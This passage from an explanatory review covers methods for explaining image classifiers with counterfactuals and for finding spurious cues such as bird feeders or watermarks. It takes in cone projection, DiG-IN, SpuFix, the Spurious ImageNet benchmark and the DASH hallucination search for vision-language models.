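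Augustin and colleagues partly answered this objection by testing three different robust networks as the helper. The counterfactuals for the same ordinary classifier varied about as little between helpers as they did with different random noise. But all three helpers were ImageNet classifiers and may have learned the same features. Augustin and colleagues also kept the cone at 30 degrees to stay close to the ordinary classifier. With cones of 15 degrees or less, features of the target class often did not appear.

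Their examples do suggest that the explained classifier has some influence. The robust ResNet50 added lettering to "granny smith" counterfactuals, but the lettering was absent when the same network served as helper for two ordinary classifiers, ConvNeXt and Swin. The method also revealed new cues in those two classifiers, which took flowers as evidence for "bee" and tiger faces as evidence for "tiger cat", a class whose training images mistakenly include actual tigers.

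Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a more direct test by applying the method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The random network never assigned the resulting images to the target class, but five other classifiers did so for 14% to 23% of them. Without cone projection, they did so for at most 4%. The helper can evidently draw features of a class that the explained network has not learned.

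For trained classifiers, Väth and colleagues again had other networks label the counterfactuals. ConvNeXt assigned 95% of its own counterfactuals to the target class, but the other trained networks with usable results assigned only 28% to 54% of them to that class. Without cone projection, this agreement fell to between 1% and 20%. For counterfactuals of the robust ResNet50, which needs no helper, agreement was 66% to 76%.

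Low agreement can mean that the counterfactual is little more than an adversarial example, or that it correctly shows a cue only this classifier uses. Väth and colleagues allow for the second possibility and conclude that users should then trust the classifier less.

They also recommend discarding every image that the classifier being explained does not assign to the target class. This would remove all the images made for the random network, but not those in which the helper supplied the visible features and invisible noise changed the decision.

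### Steering Stable Diffusion

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), presented at the CVPR conference in 2024, dropped the robust helper. It uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The sampling procedure adds no new noise along the way, so the finished image depends only on the starting noise and the numerical encodings of the text. DiG-IN adjusts these inputs until the image has the desired effect on a classifier.

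To make a counterfactual, the program first writes a caption for the photograph, such as "an image of a dog at the beach", and finds inputs that reproduce the photograph. It then replaces "dog" with "cat" in the caption, and reuses the generator's record of which words affected which parts of the image in order to preserve the layout. Finally, it adjusts the inputs in 20 steps to maximise

$$\log \hat p_t(x) - \lambda\,\|(1-S)\odot(x-x_0)\|_2^2$$

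together with a similar penalty on the generator's compressed version of the image. The mask $S$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so only changes to the background count against the result. A white object can become yellow at no cost, which the earlier distance limits made difficult.

Adversarial noise is less likely because the generator tends to produce natural images and the program averages the classifier's gradient over 16 randomly cropped copies of the image with a little noise added.

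Thirty people compared DiG-IN's images with those from an older method, diffusion counterfactuals, for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They preferred DiG-IN's in 59.5% of cases and the older method's in 18.1%, and rated the two equal in the rest. They called DiG-IN's images realistic in 76.0% of cases, against 40.4% for the older method's. These figures cover only successful attempts, because the study left out pairs in which either method failed to reach 80% confidence in the target class.

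Removing the robust helper does not fully answer the objection about faithfulness, because the caption influences what Stable Diffusion draws. Augustin and colleagues show that the caption alone is often insufficient. Changing the breed name in the caption made one picture of a Walker hound look more like a redbone, another breed, but the classifier gave "redbone" a confidence of 0.00. Optimisation raised it to 0.99. The classifier's contribution is therefore the difference between the pictures before and after optimisation, but a user who compares the final picture with the original photograph also sees the changes the generator made because of the caption.

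The generator's knowledge also sets a limit. Stable Diffusion did not recognise "Clumber" as the name of a spaniel and drew a person.

DiG-IN can also search for images on which two classifiers disagree. Augustin and colleagues used this to compare an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which labels an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. They found that CLIP labels stone arch bridges as "steel arch bridge", although ImageNet has the class "viaduct" for them. CLIP also labels a waffle on its own as "waffle iron".

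This finding also held on real photographs, so it does not depend on the generator. CLIP labels 14% of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts as "steel arch bridge". Counterfactuals that corrected the error mainly changed the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP separates the two classes by the arch's shape rather than the material.

The program also searched for images that a robust classifier recognises and an ordinary one of the same design does not. In these images, the objects kept their shape but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The robust classifier apparently relies more on shape and less on texture than the ordinary one, so a robust helper may draw features that the ordinary classifier hardly uses.

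### Later criticism and alternatives

Even a realistic counterfactual that reflects the right classifier can be hard to interpret. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, describe one that turns a jay into a bulbul, another bird, by altering the head, the feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption. Nobody can tell which changes mattered, so a user may pick the explanation they expected.

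Sobieski and colleagues allow changes only inside a region chosen beforehand, such as the head. If the decision flips, something that changed in that region must have caused it. This would also be a useful check on a suspected cue like the shark cage. However, several properties can change at once within a region, and the generator determines what a plausible filling looks like.

In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise editing an image during denoising. Early edits can spread over the whole picture, and late ones may be too weak to change the class. They also argue that quick estimates of the noise-free image are poor guides for the classifier. Both criticisms apply to the diffusion counterfactuals of 2022. DiG-IN avoids the quick estimates by running the whole denoising process before each adjustment, which takes more computation.

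FiRe keeps the noise at one level, makes up to 15 corrections, and stops when the classifier's confidence in the target reaches 85%. A separate network predicts the clean image in one step, and masks confine the edits to regions that strongly affect the classifier's score. In a test on adding or removing smiles, keeping the noise level fixed reduced FID from 31.5 to 19.1. Adding the masks reduced it to 4.0, and adjusting the correction strength and stopping early reduced it to 2.0.

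FiRe made 1,000 small face images in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as the strongest recent competitor. The cone-projection method had needed five minutes for six ImageNet pictures, on older hardware. But Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on two-way decisions about faces and chest X-rays, not on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and did not compare it with any of the three methods from Hein's group. They mainly measured whether the decision flips, how realistic the image is and how much of the original survives. A method can do well on all of these even if the change a person sees is not the one that flipped the decision.

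## How were harmful spurious features found across ImageNet, and can they be removed?

Boreiko and colleagues found the watermarks and the shark cage by chance, when a few counterfactual images looked odd. Neuhaus and colleagues instead developed a procedure that searches all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful spurious features, which trigger a class prediction even when the image contains no object of that class.

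### Splitting a class score into parts

The procedure starts from the robust ResNet50 that Boreiko and colleagues had used. Its last hidden layer turns an image $x$ into 2,048 numbers, written $\phi(x)$. Each class $k$ has its own 2,048 weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$. Multiplying each number by its weight gives a list of contributions, and the sum of the list plus the constant is the logit:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x), \qquad f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} \psi_k(x)_j + b_k$$

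Neuhaus and colleagues compute this list for every training image of a class, then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the lists vary most. Only some hummingbird photographs include a feeder, so their lists differ, and one of the directions may correspond to the feeder.

The directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are perpendicular to one another and together cover the whole space. The logit therefore splits exactly into one contribution per direction, plus a constant $c_k$ that is the same for every image:

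$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + c_k, \qquad \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\; v_l \big\rangle$$

The inner product is the image's distance from the class average $\bar\psi_k$ along the direction $v_l$. Multiplying it by the sum in front converts that distance into a change in the logit. If a direction raises some contributions by as much as it lowers others, the sum is zero, and the component does not affect the logit however much the images vary along it.

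### Giving each component a picture

To see what a component stands for, one can look at the training images with the highest $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. But these usually show the bird and the feeder together. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore also generate an image for the component, starting from a uniformly grey picture $g$:

$$z_l^{(k)} = g + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30} \alpha_l^{(k)}(g+\delta)$$

The grey starting image contains neither birds nor feeders, so anything that appears comes from the search. The budget of 30 would change each value by about 0.08 if the search spread it evenly. Like the early counterfactuals, this step needs a robust classifier, because with an ordinary one the search would produce meaningless noise. For the second hummingbird component, the search produced a feeder and no bird.

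The search raises a single component and ignores the probability of the class. If the classifier still assigns a high probability to hummingbird for the finished picture, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger that prediction. Neuhaus and colleagues used these class probabilities to choose which components a person should inspect. For each class, they generated pictures for the 128 components with the largest variance and kept the ten pictures with the highest class probability.

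A machine learning researcher then looked at each of the ten pictures next to the five training images with the highest values for that component, with heat maps for all six. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently contained the same thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the class object. Reviewing one class took about 45 seconds, and all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 features in 233 classes.

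These findings concern one robust classifier, but most classifiers in use are not robust. To see whether others had learned the same cues, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by the value of a component. For each feature they illustrated, they checked the 625 highest-ranked photographs that the robust classifier assigned to the class. Between 77 and 179 of these did not show the class object, yet three ordinary classifiers also assigned them to the class. All four networks labelled graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". These very different networks probably make the same mistakes because they share training images.

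Augustin and colleagues later checked some of the components with DiG-IN, their method for steering Stable Diffusion with a classifier. They edited photographs of other classes to increase one component. Increasing a component of "great white shark" altered the surface of the water around a fireboat and around an alligator. The classifier then labelled both pictures "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and nothing like a shark had appeared. This is closer to an experiment than sorting photographs, because strengthening the cue changes the label of the same picture, but it covers only a few examples.

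### Directions or single neurons

Singla and Feizi (2022) had already searched all of ImageNet for spurious features in *Salient ImageNet*, also with a robust ResNet50. They examined single neurons instead of directions. For each class, they took the five neurons with the highest average contribution to the logit. Five people then voted on whether each neuron responded to the object or to something else. Singla and Feizi reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, about twice as many features as Neuhaus and colleagues found.

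The two totals count different things. Singla and Feizi looked for any spurious feature, and usually accepted one if its heat map fell outside the object. Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for features that trigger the class by themselves, and they required a generated picture of the feature and for both labellers to agree.

Ranking by average contribution also tends to miss a cue that only some of the images contain. Suppose a feeder adds 6 to the logit in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and nothing in the rest, while the bird's beak adds 3 in all of them. The feeder's average contribution is 0.9, so it ranks below the beak. PCA picks out the feeder instead, because the feeder's contribution has a variance of 4.6 and the beak's has none.

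The components, which are perpendicular directions, also overlap less than neurons do. To compare the two directly, Neuhaus and colleagues computed components on Singla and Feizi's network. For the class "groom", four of the top five neurons responded to nearly the same photographs, yet the voters had labelled three of those four spurious and the other not spurious. Three of the top five components for that class showed different cues: the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees. For "hummingbird", the components included one for the feeder, while the neurons did not.

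A network with 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes must also use the same neurons for many classes, so one neuron can respond to the object in one class and to the background in another.

### The Spurious ImageNet test

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet to measure how strongly any ImageNet classifier depends on these features. They chose 100 of the features, each from a different class, and collected 75 real photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the class object.

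The score compares these photographs with ordinary test images of the class. For "hummingbird", it is the chance that the classifier assigns the class a higher probability on a random picture of the bird than on a random picture of a feeder or red flowers with no hummingbird. This is an AUC, and the final score is its mean over the 100 classes. A classifier that does not rely on the cues should score close to 1.

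| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, fine-tuned from ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G CLIP, pre-trained on larger collections | 89.8% | 0.919 |

The robust classifier did much worse than chance on three classes: "flagpole" (AUC 0.279), "bookshop" (0.332) and "Band Aid" (0.246). The flagpole result means that the classifier usually gave the label "flagpole" higher confidence for an image of an American flag without a pole than for an image of a real flagpole.

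The gap between 0.630 and 0.803 may not be due to robust training, although Moayeri and colleagues had found that such training can increase reliance on context. ConvNeXt-L also has a different architecture and is far more accurate. Comparing with the ordinary ResNet50 instead removes most of the difference in architecture, but not the difference in accuracy. A classifier that is often unsure about real hummingbirds gets a lower AUC even if feeders have little effect on it.

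Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the candidate photographs by the robust classifier's own components, which also biases the comparison against that classifier. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because Singla and Feizi's robust network was not used in the selection and scored almost as badly, at 0.651.

A second selection effect applies to all the scores, because a photograph could enter the test set only if at least two of four chosen classifiers (the robust one and three ordinary ones) had mislabelled it. The scores therefore don't show how often a classifier would mislabel a random picture of a feeder.

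More training data with finer labels helped. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with some 21,000 classes, including "flag", "bird feeder" and "eucalyptus". Training a network to label bird feeders encourages it to distinguish them from birds. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.943 after training on ImageNet-21k and 0.910 after fine-tuning (further training) on the usual 1,000 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues write that fine-tuning generally loses part of the benefit, but in their results another network, Swin-B, rose from 0.808 to 0.877 after fine-tuning.

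A model can have a high AUC and still misclassify most of the images, because the AUC only compares probabilities, regardless of which class the model predicts. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it labels more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill as "quill". It is only a little less confident about them than about real quills. For "puck", with an AUC of 0.69, it mislabels every picture. Pucks are tiny or invisible in most of the training photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned the object, only the players and the edge of the rink.

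### Removing the features with SpuFix

Because the logit is a sum, one can take a known spurious component out of it without retraining the network. SpuFix, the repair proposed by Neuhaus and colleagues, lets the spurious components of class $k$, collected in the set $\mathcal S_k$, lower the logit but never raise it. The repaired logit is

$$c_k + \sum_{l\notin\mathcal S_k} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \sum_{l\in\mathcal S_k} \min\{0,\, \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)\}$$

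In an invented example, a photograph shows a feeder but no bird. The object components contribute −2 to the "hummingbird" logit, the feeder +6 and the constant +1. The logit is therefore 5, which beats a rival class at 3. Removing the feeder's contribution lowers the logit to −1, and the rival wins. Unlike real contributions, these are not relative to the class average.

In a photograph of a bird at a partly hidden feeder, the bird contributes 5 to its class's logit, the feeder 3 and the constant 1. SpuFix removes the feeder's contribution, lowering the logit from 9 to 6, which is still higher than another class's logit of 3. If the bird is hard to make out, though, its class might score below the other one without the feeder's contribution.

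The components belong to the robust ResNet50, but SpuFix can also repair other classifiers. For each spurious component, it looks for the direction in the other network's last layer that rises and falls most closely with it over the training images of the class:

$$b_l^{(k)} \;\propto\; \sum_{s\in I_k} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of those images and $\tilde\psi_k$ is the other network's list of contributions. Images with unusually large and unusually small feeder components shift the direction in opposite ways. SpuFix then removes the positive contributions along these directions, which requires no further labeling.

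The last column of the table below shows the share of the gap to a perfect score of 1 that SpuFix closed, calculated from the scores Neuhaus and colleagues reported.

| Classifier | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet50 | 0.651 | 0.764 | 32% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
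| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-L, fine-tuned from ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 3% |

On the robust ResNet50, the repair raised the score for 95 of the 100 classes, including from 0.332 to 0.932 for "bookshop". Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but some of the lost correct answers had relied on spurious features, for instance when cropping had removed the puck from a picture labelled "puck". For most other classifiers, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points.

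Testing SpuFix this way is somewhat circular because the same components were used to select the photographs and define the repair. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected a small sample of 30 more photographs without using any classifier, ten each of bird feeders, Venetian-style canals and buildings, and American flags. The robust ResNet50 labelled 21 of them with the class associated with the cue: "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole", respectively. With SpuFix, it did so for 7.

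The gains are much smaller for the classifiers people would want to use. These have less to correct, but that can't be the whole reason, because SpuFix also removes a smaller share of it. The transfer between networks doesn't explain the gap by itself either, since SpuFix worked nearly as well on Singla and Feizi's robust network as the original repair did on the network it was built for. More likely, ordinary networks represent the cue differently, so one matched direction captures only part of it. Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet classifier because it has almost no drawbacks. That is reasonable advice, but a fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L relies on feeders and flags about as much after the repair as before.

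### Searching without a robust classifier

Newer methods look for such cues directly in the network being studied. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and can run with one missing. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove each of the 196 patches in turn and record how far the confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object.

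With this measure, Kang and colleagues found that networks of the same architecture rely on surroundings to considerably different degrees depending on how they were trained. Watermarks were again among the common cues. But the method needs a box around every object, and it marks where a cue is in the image without identifying what it is. It also uses only correctly classified pictures of the class, so it can't show that a cue alone would trigger the class.

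An AI agent can do the part of the work that Neuhaus and colleagues gave to a person. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose what a vision model might rely on, then generate and edit images to test the idea. After reaching a conclusion, the agent generates new images with and without the suspected cue. If the vision model's scores don't differ as predicted, the agent starts again. It usually settles on a conclusion after two to four rounds.

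Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models, each given a known reliance of one of 18 kinds, and its answers improved over repeated rounds. In existing models, the agent found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Both sets of images in the agent's final check contain the object, so the check can show that a classroom is a spurious feature that raises the score for a teacher. It does not show that CLIP would detect a teacher in an empty classroom.

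Hein's group returned to that stricter question with models that answer questions about images. Such a model replies in words and has no separate weights for a class like "hummingbird", so class-wise PCA can't be applied to it. *DASH*, which Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein presented at ICCV in 2025, instead searches for photographs in which a model reports an object that isn't there.

The search begins with queries for one object, which are either texts written by a language model or pictures from an image generator. The program adjusts the pictures until the model under test reports that the object is present while a separate object detector doesn't find it. It then looks up similar real photographs in a huge web collection and keeps those that fool the model but not the detector. It uses these photographs as new queries to find more of the same kind, and groups similar ones into clusters. A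 cluster matters more than a single mistake because it shows that the error is systematic.

Augustin and colleagues ran the search on three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, for 380 objects. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images, or roughly 17 clusters per object for each model. The detector replaces the human labellers, so its misses can cause errors in the results. People checked a sample to see how often this happened.

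The group made a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from these images. According to the project page for *DASH*, the benchmark covers 70 objects, with 1,341 photographs that contain the object and 1,341 that don't but have led models to report it. A model that said every object was present would score 50%. Accurate labels are essential because a mislabelled photograph makes a right answer count as an error. *RePOPE* (2025) found that correcting the labels of POPE, an older and widely used test of the same ability, noticeably changed the ranking of models.

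The images can also serve as training data. Fine-tuning PaliGemma on photographs that had led it to answer wrongly raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0%. *DASH* (2025) lists the unmodified model at 62.0% in another comparison, which would make the gain 6.0 points instead of 11.6. The fine-tuned model still gets almost a third of the answers wrong.

Scores for newer models vary widely. Wizwand's *Discriminative Hallucination Detection on DASH*, a web leaderboard with entries from March 2026, lists 74.6% for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and 68.3% for InternVL-3.5 with 8 billion. InternVL-3.5 with 14 billion scores only 55.8%, so larger models are not necessarily better. These are small open models, and the strongest current systems may do better. But *FINER* (2026) reports that even frontier models wrongly confirm details when a question describes an image almost correctly.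 *DO-Bench* (2026) separates two causes of such errors by varying how strongly the context suggests an object and how visible the object is. Larger models were often better at seeing the object but could still let the context override what they saw.
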